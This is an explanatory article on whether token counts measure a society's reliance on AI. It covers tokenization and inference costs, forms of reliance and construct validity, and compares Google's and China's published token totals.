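# Token volumes and usage data as measures of society's reliance on AI

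## How AI use is counted in tokens

A token is the unit of text, image or sound data that an AI model reads or writes. For a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, a token is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Companies that run these models count tokens to bill customers and plan computing capacity. Some of them also publish token counts, as do the Chinese government and a few platforms that pass customers' requests to models. Officials and journalists now cite these figures as measures of how much people use AI.

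### From text to tokens

In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model processes it. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives an example using tiktoken, the company's free tokenizer, which splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space is grouped with the word after it. The tokenizer then replaces each token with a number, and the model works on the numbers.

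The encoding, a fixed vocabulary of pieces that differs from model to model, determines where text is cut. The encoding for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also splits that sentence into six tokens, but it cuts the first word into "t", "ikt" and "oken". For other strings, the number of tokens changes too. The sum "2 + 2 = 4" takes five tokens in the encoding of the older GPT-3 models and seven in GPT-4o's, while a Japanese birthday greeting of nine characters takes 14 in the older encoding and 8 in GPT-4o's. A company that changed encodings could therefore report fewer tokens for the same Japanese conversations.

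The count also includes much that the user never typed. Images use tokens according to their size and level of detail, as OpenAI's *Counting tokens* explains, and descriptions of the tools the model may call use tokens too. In an example from the tiktoken guide, a user asks, "What's the weather like in San Francisco?", which is about ten tokens by the four-character rule. The software around the model adds a one-sentence instruction and the description of a weather-lookup tool, which brings the input to 105 tokens for GPT-4 and 101 for GPT-4o, which uses a different encoding.

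### What happens between a request and an answer

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole request in one pass, with many tokens in parallel. For each token, it stores a pair of intermediate results, a "key" and a "value", in working memory called the KV cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through all of the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training) and uses the stored results for all earlier tokens. Decode stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, as *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025) describes.

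So a long answer ties up a machine in a way that a long question does not. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that the cost of decode grows with the length of the output and also with the amount of stored context. Memory is often what runs short. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives the size of the KV cache for one request as

M = 2 · L · ℓ · d · (h_kv / h) · b

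where L is the number of layers in the model, ℓ the number of tokens, d the width of the model's internal vectors, h_kv / h the ratio of key-value heads to attention heads (the parallel units that relate tokens to one another), and b the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8 key-value heads for 32 attention heads, and it stores each number in two bytes. A request of 32,000 tokens then takes about 4 GB, or roughly 130 KB per token. For the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the figure at 500 KB per token.

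A machine that serves twenty such requests at once needs twenty times the memory. When memory runs out, the operator has to take fewer requests at a time or interrupt some. The engineering reason for counting tokens instead of requests is that one request to the small Llama model might need 4 GB of memory and the next 4 MB.

### Input, output, reasoning and cached tokens

Providers, the companies that run models and serve the output to customers, sort tokens by type because the types cost different amounts. Input tokens are everything the model receives, and output tokens are everything it generates. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI hides these reasoning tokens from the answer text but bills them as output, so a customer can be charged for many more tokens than appear in a one-line reply.

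An example helps explain cached tokens. Suppose someone pastes in a 3,000-token contract and asks five questions about it. Each question is 50 tokens long, and each answer is 200. The model keeps no memory between turns, so the software resends the whole conversation with every question. The input grows from 3,050 tokens for the first question to 4,050 for the fifth, for a total of 17,750. The conversation itself, including the contract, contains only 4,250 tokens. Of the 17,750 input tokens, 14,500 repeat text from earlier in the conversation.

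A provider that has stored the results for repeated prompt text can skip the prefill for it, which cuts the cost per token by up to about 90%, according to *Tutti* (2026). Repeated text makes up most of the traffic from agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. On OpenRouter, a large routing platform, cached prompts account for more than 85% of the tokens that agents use, Inc. Russia reported, citing figures from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the platform.

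Companies differ on whether they count repeated text as input. OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting* explains that OpenRouter's records for Anthropic's interface follow the convention of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and list cached tokens separately from input tokens. Under OpenAI's convention, input tokens include cached ones. The contract conversation would show 17,750 input tokens under OpenAI's convention and at most 3,250 under Anthropic's.

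Providers can set separate prices for input, cached input and output tokens, and these prices also depend on the model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that combines computer science and economics, describes the token as a factor of production, because making one uses processors, memory and electricity, and as a medium of exchange, because customers pay by the token. It also calls the token a unit of account that objectively measures how complex a task is and how productive the AI has been.

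The claim about measuring tasks looks too strong, and the survey's own model shows why. It writes the quality of an answer as

Y = A · f(K, L, M) · e^ε

with A for the ability of the underlying model, K for computing capital, L for human labour, M for the tokens spent along the way and ε for chance. He and colleagues let K and M stand in for each other: a small model can spend a great many reasoning tokens on an answer that a large model reaches with few. Two equally good answers to the same question can then carry very different counts. OpenAI's help page gives customers much the same warning in practical terms, advising them to compare models by the total cost of finishing a task, because models split text differently and generate different amounts of it.

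### Where a request can be counted

Suppose the user types the earlier San Francisco weather question into a travel company's app. The app adds its instruction and tool description and sends everything to a routing platform, which forwards it to a company that runs the chosen model. The answer comes back along the same path with a usage record attached. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* shows an example of such a record, with 13 input tokens and 7 output tokens, for a total of 20.

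The app's maker is in the best position to know who asked and why, and it gets the token count with each reply, but app makers publish little of this information in tokens. Google reported one billion users for its Gemini app in its results for the third quarter of 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. For its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, it gave a rate of 32 billion tokens a minute, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many tokens a typical user uses.

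A request may next pass through a routing platform, though many go directly to the model's provider. OpenRouter connects its customers to more than 80 providers and, unless a customer says otherwise, picks one by price and availability, so two identical requests may go to different companies (一色, *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, a Japanese guide to the service). The platform logs each request's time, model, provider, token counts and speed, and whether the model used tools, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz. The researchers worked from these records without access to the text of any request or answer.

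OpenRouter publishes token totals by model every day, after removing the requests that customers keep private. The *AI Gateway Leaderboards* from Vercel, a web-hosting company with a similar service, give percentage shares and ranks but no absolute volumes, and they include an app only if its owner agrees.

Even at this one point, the token count of a reply can be ambiguous. OpenRouter sometimes makes several calls to a model before it returns an answer. In one such mode, the main token fields cover only the last call, while the cost field covers all the calls and a separate field gives their total tokens.

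The router sends each request to the company whose machines run the model. This company may be the model's developer or a cloud host, which rents out computing power and runs other companies' models on it. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the host can count every token it processes without the developer counting any. Any host that charges by the token has to keep such a count. Vercel ranks providers by token volume, which shows outsiders the order of the hosts on its own service but not their size. OpenRouter takes its figures from each provider's own tokenizer and cautions in *Daily token totals for top 50 models* that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable.

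Developers count the tokens that pass through their own apps and APIs. Google has been the most open about publishing its total, but it does not report how much comes from video, images and audio, as The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* noted of the October 2025 figure. A national total, such as the one from China's National Data Administration, presumably adds up counts held by many companies. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, noted that no independent data was available to verify the administration's March figures.

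The last place tokens can be counted is the user's own device. If the travel app ran a small open-weight model on a phone or laptop, prefill and decode would work just as they do in a data centre, and the software could count the tokens. But no request would leave the machine, so no router, host or developer could include those tokens in its total.

### What gets published

Published figures on AI use come in three kinds. Total volumes give the number of tokens a company or country processed in a given period. *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (TechNode, 2026), for example, reports a Chinese total of more than 500 trillion a day as of June 2026. Routing statistics give the number of tokens that passed through one platform, usually split by model or developer. Usage-based indices classify samples of real conversations or requests by task, purpose or manner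 of use, rather than measuring volume. Anthropic publishes such analyses, and OpenAI published one in a report on how people use ChatGPT.

News reports can mistake one platform's token count for a worldwide total. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026) gave 252 trillion tokens as the worldwide total for the last full week of November 2026. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* had earlier reported that "AI models worldwide" processed 172 trillion in a week of October. Both numbers come from OpenRouter alone. The November figure is equivalent to 36 trillion a day, about 7% of the daily count that China alone reported for June. Even if the Chinese count were ten times too high, the true number would still exceed OpenRouter's. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* state that they cover neither the whole market nor the traffic on providers'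 own APIs, and that token volume is not a count of requests, users or spending.

There is less agreement about what a correctly labelled total would mean. Experts quoted in Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) called token volume "a key indicator of AI adoption". The Decoder, by contrast, read Google's number as mainly a measure of computing load, inflated by models that reason at length before answering. The Decoder has the better case on the level of use, because a weather question of ten tokens reaches the model as a hundred. But China reports a rise from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to 500 trillion, which is harder to attribute to added tokens alone. A large part of that rise probably comes from more people and more software using AI for more things.

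Token counts attract attention because they seem to bear on larger questions than adoption, such as how much of their work people now hand over to AI, how far a society has come to depend on a few similar models, and how often AI output decides matters that a person would once have thought through. A usage record holds the time, model, provider and number of tokens, but not whether anyone read the answer, checked it or acted on it. It is therefore an open question what such records can show about a society, and what other evidence is needed alongside them.

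## What reliance on AI means, and how an indicator can fail to measure it

Engineers and psychologists studied how people rely on machines long before language models existed, mostly in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this work and treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. Trust here means the expectation that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to switch it on. A survey that asks people how much they trust AI therefore doesn't measure how much they rely on it.

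People can also rely on a machine too much or too little. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call this kind of overreliance misuse, and they call the neglect of useful automation disuse. Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. How much people use a machine is a poor guide to whether they rely on it wisely. The Royal Majesty's crew presumably used the navigation system about as much on the day it failed as on any other day.

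### Forms of reliance on AI

Reliance on AI, in the broadest sense, means letting an outcome depend on AI output. It is usually a matter of degree and takes several forms that can occur separately.

Use alone is the weakest case. Someone who asks a chatbot for rhymes for a birthday poem, dislikes them all and writes the poem herself has used AI, but nothing depends on the output.

Delegation means handing AI a task and the choices involved in doing it. A man who tells an agent to sort 3,000 old holiday photos into albums, and lets it decide what the albums should be, has delegated the whole job. But if he would never have done it himself, the agent hasn't replaced his judgment, and he would hardly notice if the service shut down.

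Dependence is how much worse outcomes would be without the AI, once people had had time to adjust. For example, a radiologist in a remote hospital might read every scan herself and then assess each spot a model has marked. Some of those spots are tumours she missed, and the hospital can't find a second radiologist to hire. The hospital would therefore miss more cancers without the model, even though she hands none of her tasks over to it.

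Displacement of judgment occurs when AI output that nobody assesses settles a decision that a person used to make by her own assessment. For example, a loan officer at a credit union is supposed to read each application and treat a model's score as advice, but she has stopped reading the applications and simply follows the score. The credit union has not delegated the decision to the model, because its rules still require her to make it. If the model disappeared, she could go back to reading applications and might decide just as well.

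Monoculture is a property of many decisions taken together. It exists when they rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. For example, a thousand fruit growers might check the same AI frost forecast every evening. Each grower weighs it against experience and decides alone whether to cover the trees, and the national weather service offers an equally good forecast, so there is no delegation, displacement or dependence. But if the AI forecast misses a frost, many of the growers will leave their trees uncovered on the same night.

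*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) also includes reliance on similar models and similar datasets. This broader definition suits language models better, because models from different companies may still share errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that a group's decisions can get worse overall when all its members adopt one algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for any single member.

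Whether monoculture is harmful is a separate question. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common charge that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many. But they accept that several different algorithms can draw on more information than a single one of similar quality.

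### The argument about lost influence

Concern about a whole society's reliance on AI usually involves several of these forms together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to exert it. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have less reason to represent its citizens. Competition would drive the change even if no AI system sought power, because firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that didn't.

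Kulveit and colleagues derive this forecast from incentives, and it depends on how capable AI becomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But even someone who doubts the forecast can use the argument to see what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A count of corporate decisions would include a factory closure settled with a few hundred tokens, but not a film script polished with a million. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people think from AI that takes over their influence.

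### Construct validity

Nobody can observe a society's reliance on AI directly, so researchers have to infer it from quantities they can observe. Social scientists call such a thing a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity gets limited attention in AI evaluation.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the problem with the example of socioeconomic status. The simplest way to measure status is by income, which assumes that the two are the same. This works well enough for a chief executive and a barista, but it fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

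A more serious failure occurred when American hospitals used statistical models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The programmes were for patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predicted care costs instead. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with similar needs. In one model that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The selection would have been wrong even if the cost records were completely accurate.

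Token counts resemble those cost records, since companies keep them for billing and have good reason to make them accurate, but that accuracy doesn't show that they measure reliance. Jacobs and Wallach describe several checks on a measure. One is that it shouldn't vary with things unrelated to the construct, but token counts change when a company changes its tokenizer. Another is that it should agree with accepted measures of the same construct, which is hard to test because there seems to be no accepted measure of dependence on AI. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree, so a weak measure of dependence may still be a good measure of something else, such as computing load.

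### From tokens to reliance in four premises

Someone who takes rising token counts as a sign of rising reliance has to believe roughly the following:

1. Token counts track use.
2. Use tracks delegated work.
3. Delegated work tracks dependence.
4. The counted part represents the whole.

A formula shows how the premises fit together. Let T be the number of tokens counted and c the share of all tokens that the count covers. Let u be the number of uses per token, w the amount of delegated work per use, and d the dependence per unit of delegated work. Total dependence is then

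D = (T / c) · u · w · d

This is true by definition, at least if dependence can be added up across tasks. Growth in T matches growth in D only if c, u, w and d hold steady or their changes cancel out. For example, if counted tokens rise tenfold but each use needs five times as many tokens as before, and nothing else changes, dependence only doubles.

Token counts stop tracking use when the number of tokens per use changes. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokens that 404 engineers at JetBrains, a software company, used in coding agents over five weeks with their commits, which are saved changes to the code. A new model came out during the study, and in weeks when engineers used it, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. A few heavy users can also move a total by themselves. In this study, the heaviest third of the engineers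 accounted for 79% of all tokens.

AI use stops tracking delegated work when people use AI without delegating much to it, or discard what it produces. The JetBrains data suggest that the connection is loose at best. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, a week at the 90th percentile of token use consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%.

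This evidence against the premise is weaker than it looks, because commits record finished code and people can delegate other things. In a company survey, technical staff reported in 89% of their evaluations of coding agents that they had used the agent that week for something besides coding, such as analysis, research or planning. Some of that was surely delegated work that never led to a commit. But when the survey asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% of answers included experiments and learning that had not yet produced anything tangible. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that token spend measures how much engineers use agents but is a poor measure of what that use produced. Within one company, then, tokens indicate use fairly well, but inferences beyond use are less reliable.

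The amount of work people delegate to AI is a poor measure of their dependence on it when they could easily do without that work, or when a small amount of delegated work matters a great deal.

A count of some AI usage stops representing the whole when the uncounted usage is different or grows at a different rate. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. A small sample can still show the trend if its share stays the same. But if OpenRouter's share rose from 2% to 4%, its count would double even if the world used no more AI. Adding up counts from many companies would not fully solve this, because providers disclose selectively and some figures cover only output tokens while others cover all tokens processed, as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) notes.

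### A clinic and a hobby coder

Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort patients by urgency, and no nurse reviews the order. The model makes 200 decisions a day at 500 tokens each, or 100,000 tokens in all. A wrong decision could leave someone having a heart attack in the waiting room.

Now suppose a hobbyist spends a Saturday building a video game for fun with a coding agent. Borri and colleagues found that the average coding request on OpenRouter takes 61,007 tokens, so two such requests use more tokens than the clinic does in a day. If he makes 80 requests, he uses about 4.9 million tokens, as many as the clinic uses in seven weeks. Longer tasks can take far more, and the first runs of SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026). The clinic uses 36.5 million in a full year, for 73,000 decisions.

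Both cases involve real use and delegation, and the hobbyist may well have delegated more work than the clinic. But token counts don't measure dependence. If the agent vanished, the hobbyist would lose a game that nobody was relying on.

Odd cases would average out in a large token total if the mix of uses stayed stable and high-stakes uses made up a fair share of the tokens. The second condition looks doubtful. Agent and coding tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the tokens in a sample of OpenRouter requests that Borri and colleagues examined. Ten thousand clinics like this one would make two million triage decisions a day with one billion tokens. China reported more than 500 trillion tokens a day for June 2026, so if all those clinics adopted or abandoned the model, the national total would change by only about 0.0002%.

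### The withdrawal test

The description above doesn't show how dependent the clinic is on the AI. One way to find out is to imagine taking the AI away, giving people a fixed time to adjust, and comparing their results with those they got using it.

Suppose nurses sorted 90 of every 100 patients correctly before the clinic adopted the model, and the model sorts 95 correctly. If the nurses keep practising, they are back at 90 three months after the model is withdrawn, and the clinic's dependence is 5 patients in 100. If the clinic has instead cut triage posts and the remaining staff are out of practice (studies of lost skill bear on how likely this is), they manage only 80 after three months, and the dependence is 15. Of those 15 patients, 5 reflect the improvement the model brought and 10 reflect ability the clinic has lost.

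The clinic uses 100,000 tokens a day in both versions, which is a bigger problem for token counts than the comparison with the hobbyist. An analyst could try to correct for the hobbyist by giving medical tokens more weight than coding tokens, but no weighting by type of use can distinguish two clinics that send identical requests to the same model.

The test also requires deciding what to withdraw. If one company's model disappears, the clinic may buy a competitor's within a month, but if all AI triage disappears, it has to find nurses. A clinic that could hire nurses if it alone lost its model might find none if ten thousand clinics lost theirs in the same week. Monoculture can therefore turn modest dependence in each place into severe dependence overall, and adding up dependence across tasks, as the formula does, can understate the total.

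Financial regulators have begun to ask similar questions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which advises financial authorities around the world, published a report on monitoring AI adoption through direct and indirect indicators. For outside companies that supply AI to banks, the FSB suggests indicators of criticality, concentration and substitutability. Substitutability comes closest to the withdrawal test because it concerns what a bank could use instead. Outages and bans partly carry out the test on real users, although an outage of a few hours gives them hardly any time to adjust.

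### The case for token counts

Token counts have two advantages over surveys. First, they record what people did rather than what people remember or believe. The difference can be large. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster. Second, token counts are available sooner. OpenRouter publishes its totals every day, while a careful national survey often takes months.

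Tokens also cost money to produce, which makes token counts harder to inflate than clicks or sign-ups. Someone who pays for a billion tokens probably expects to get something from them. The counts are easier to inflate when the person using the tokens isn't paying for them. Agarwal and colleagues mention a Meta employee who set up a leaderboard where staff competed to use the most tokens. It came down after the press reported on it. Amazon shut down a similar leaderboard and called token usage a "deeply flawed" measure of how its teams used AI.

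The best evidence that token counts carry information about something larger comes from Borri and colleagues. They separated out agentic tokens, those in responses that end with the model calling an outside software tool. They then estimated each American company's exposure to AI agents from how its share price tended to move with the weekly growth of agentic tokens on OpenRouter. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. A broader measure, which combined growth in all tokens, spending and daily users, did not predict job postings once the researchers controlled for agentic exposure.

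In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this is some evidence of predictive validity for one kind of token, and it suggests that sorting tokens by what the model did with them is worthwhile. The evidence is indirect, because share prices reflect what investors expect and the researchers did not observe how many tokens each company used. Slower hiring is also not the same as dependence, since a company could cut its job postings because of AI and still be able to hire people again if the AI went away.

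## Monthly and daily token totals from companies and governments

Google's published token totals go back to May 2024, and China's to the start of that year. Both are now at least five times what they were a year ago. It is unclear exactly what either total includes, and no outside body audits them.

### Google's total

*I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), an edited version of the Google chief executive's speech to developers in May 2026, put the company's total at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The total was about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. Google also gave figures of over 980 trillion for June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion in October 2025. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* attributes the June figure to a Google product manager and the head of Google DeepMind.

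The Decoder correctly pointed out in October 2025 that growth in Google's total had slowed. The total doubled about every two months between May 2024 and May 2025, but rose by only a third from June to October 2025. Growth then picked up, and the total doubled roughly every five and a half months until May 2026. These rates are based on only five totals over two years, and Google chose when to publish each one.

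Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption, with many of them "representing a problem being solved". But the total covers tokens processed "across our surfaces", which he didn't define in the speech. The surfaces presumably include every product that runs on Google's models, such as the Gemini app, which had more than 900 million monthly users at the time, and the AI features in Maps, YouTube and Docs. Search is presumably included too, and its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with many search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users. Someone who searches for a pharmacy's opening hours may get a summary they didn't ask for and scroll past it without reading it.

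Google doesn't report the number of summaries or how many tokens each one takes. Suppose each of those 2.5 billion people triggers one summary a day, and each summary takes 5,000 tokens because the model has to read several web pages first. Summaries would then use 375 trillion tokens a month, or about 12% of Google's total. If Google then showed summaries on twice as many searches, the total would rise by another 12% without anyone changing their habits.

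The total may also include tokens used by Google's own staff. Pichai said in the same speech that the company's internal AI tools for developers were processing more than three trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March. That is about 90 trillion a month, nine times what the whole company processed in May 2024. If the total includes these tokens, they make up about 3% of it.

Google also publishes the rate at which its models process tokens "via direct API use by our customers". This rate was 7 billion a minute in October 2025 (Google, 2025) and about 19 billion by May 2026. Over a 30-day month, these rates add up to about 302 trillion and 821 trillion tokens, so the API's share of Google's total was roughly 23% in October 2025 and 26% in May 2026. This assumes that the total includes API traffic, which seems likely because Pichai presented the API rate as part of the explanation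 for the total. It also assumes that the rate is an average over day and night. If it is a peak rate, the API's share is smaller.

So about three-quarters of Google's tokens probably come from its own products and staff, and a quarter from outside developers who chose to use a Google model. Outside use is easier to track because Google updates its API rate every three months. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Google's 52x AI Growth*, quotes a rate of over 10 billion tokens a minute from the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025. The rate had passed 16 billion by April 2026, according to Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), and was about 22 billion in July, according to his *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), which gives no new monthly total.

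*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026. That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, slightly more than all of Google processed a year earlier. If the API's share were still about a quarter, Google's total would have passed 5 quadrillion tokens a month by then, but this is a guess based on two earlier data points.

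### Other companies

Microsoft told investors in April 2025 that Foundry, its service for calling models from many developers, had processed over 100 trillion tokens in the quarter, including a record 50 trillion in the last month. Tunguz (2025) quotes the statement but miscalculates the comparison with Google's total. Fifty trillion a month is about 1.7 trillion a day, but he treats 1.7 trillion as the monthly figure, divides by 30 again and finds that Google processed 574 times as many tokens as Foundry. The correct ratio for his figures is about 20. Even that is too high, because he compares the total Google announced in July with Microsoft's figure for the spring, and Google's total had doubled in between. Using the 480 trillion Google reported in May gives a ratio of about ten.

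Tunguz also reports 2 trillion tokens a day in September 2025 for Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. He assumes 5 to 10 trillion a day for OpenAI and Anthropic, and in a footnote he calls these numbers "estimates from thin air". People who repeat the numbers can easily leave out the footnote.

Some companies announce growth in token use without giving totals. In its first week, Tencent's Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times as many token calls as the previous version, TechNode reported. Readers can't calculate a total from this multiple, which may be large mainly because few people used the old model.

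### China's daily count

China's National Data Administration compiles the count of daily token use that Chinese officials usually cite. Its head, Liu Liehong, said use rose from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion at the end of June 2025 (TechNode, 2025). In April 2026 he gave daily totals of just over 1 trillion for the start of 2025, 100 trillion for the end of that year and 140 trillion for March 2026 (Fujian government, 2026). A senior official of the National Bureau of Statistics also cited the March figure (TechNode, 2026). In November 2026 the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies was still citing the March figure, with the administration's monitoring data as the source (Global Times, *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion*, 2026).

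The figure of 500 trillion a day for June 2026 seems to come from a different source. State television reported it in August, and the fuller text of that report in 凤凰网's *中国日均词元调用量突破500万亿，国产大模型稳居全球第一梯队* (2026) doesn't mention who compiled the figure or what it covers. In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, gave about 500 trillion for June in a report on the price and performance of AI services, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026).

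About a week later, CCID, another institute under the same ministry, put the June figure at just over 175 trillion tokens a day, as reported in IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026). The two institutes' figures for the same month differ by a factor of almost three, and neither institute seems to have publicly explained the gap.

If 140 trillion in March and 500 trillion in June belonged to one series, daily use would have risen 257% in three months, after rising 40% in the previous three. CCID's figure would mean a rise of 25%. Google's API rate rose about 38% between its April and July announcements, which makes CCID's figure look more like a continuation of the earlier trend. A sudden jump would also be a little surprising because CAICT found that the average price of Chinese AI services had nearly doubled since the second half of 2025, which would normally hold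 back demand. However, the analysts Global Times consulted saw the combination of rising prices and rising use as a sign of very strong demand.

A change of scope could explain only a small part of the jump. CAICT described the June level as nearly four times that of December 2025, which implies about 130 trillion a day in December, whereas the National Data Administration gave 100 trillion. CAICT apparently counts about 30% more than the administration does. If the same was true in March, CAICT's method would have given about 180 trillion a day for that month, and the count would still have risen 2.7-fold by June. The rest of the jump would be real growth or an undisclosed change in CAICT's method since December. The 140 trillion for March and the 500 trillion for June probably belong to different series, so a growth rate calculated from one to the other doesn't mean much.

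CAICT and CCID might disagree because only one of them counts cached tokens, which can make up most of the input. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (2026) describes a call-centre consultancy where 96% of the input to its own AI agents in September was old conversation being reread. If 65% of all tokens in China were cached and CCID left them out, 500 trillion would shrink to 175 trillion. An unstated counting rule like this could explain the whole gap, though there is no evidence that CCID used one.

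Both figures are too large to come mainly from people chatting. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June, according to an official survey cited by Global Times. A daily total of 500 trillion tokens would average about 700,000 per user, or roughly half a million words in English, which is most of *War and Peace*. Even 175 trillion would average 250,000 tokens per user.

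During China's Double 11 shopping festival, Alibaba sold 100,000 monthly memberships of its AI office tool, QwenWork. Global Times put their total value at about 2 trillion tokens, or some 670,000 a day for each member. The average user of free chatbots is very unlikely to use as many tokens as a paying QwenWork member, so software and agents that companies run probably account for most of China's total.

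The table lists the main company and government figures. The third column converts each one to trillions of tokens in a 30-day month.

| Date | Published figure | Trillions a month | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 9.7 | Google, all surfaces | Pichai |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion a month | 480 | Google, all surfaces | Pichai |
| June 2025 | over 980 trillion a month | 980 | Google, all surfaces | The Decoder |
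| October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 | Google, all surfaces | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 | Google, all surfaces | Pichai |
| October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 302 | Google, API only | Google |
| February 2026 | over 10 billion a minute | 432 | Google, API only | Tunguz |
| April 2026 | over 16 billion a minute | 691 | Google, API only | Pichai |
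| May 2026 | about 19 billion a minute | 821 | Google, API only | Pichai |
| July 2026 | about 22 billion a minute | 950 | Google, API only | Pichai |
| October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 1,382 | Google, API only | Rijo |
| Spring 2025 | 50 trillion in a month | 50 | Microsoft Foundry | Tunguz |
| September 2025 | 2 trillion a day | 60 | Together AI, open-weight models | Tunguz |
| Start of 2024 | 100 billion a day | 3 | China, National Data Administration | TechNode |
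| Start of 2025 | just over 1 trillion a day | 30 | China, National Data Administration | Fujian government |
| June 2025 | over 30 trillion a day | 900 | China, National Data Administration | TechNode |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 3,000 | China, National Data Administration | Fujian government |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 4,200 | China, National Data Administration | Fujian government |
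| June 2026 | about 500 trillion a day | 15,000 | China, CAICT | Global Times |
| June 2026 | over 175 trillion a day | 5,250 | China, CCID | IT之家 |

### Setting the totals against a world estimate

Exponential View, a research firm, estimated in 2026 that AI models worldwide process more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month, 14 times as many as a year earlier, Exame (2026) reported. At 500 trillion a day, China processes 15 quadrillion a month, about half of the world total. Google's 3.2 quadrillion is another 11%. If these figures can be combined, that would leave about 12 quadrillion for everyone else, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

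The estimate for the rest of the world depends heavily on which Chinese figure is subtracted from the world total. CCID's figure of 175 trillion tokens a day is only 5.25 quadrillion a month, which lowers China's share from a half to about a sixth and raises the rest of the world's total to more than 21 quadrillion.

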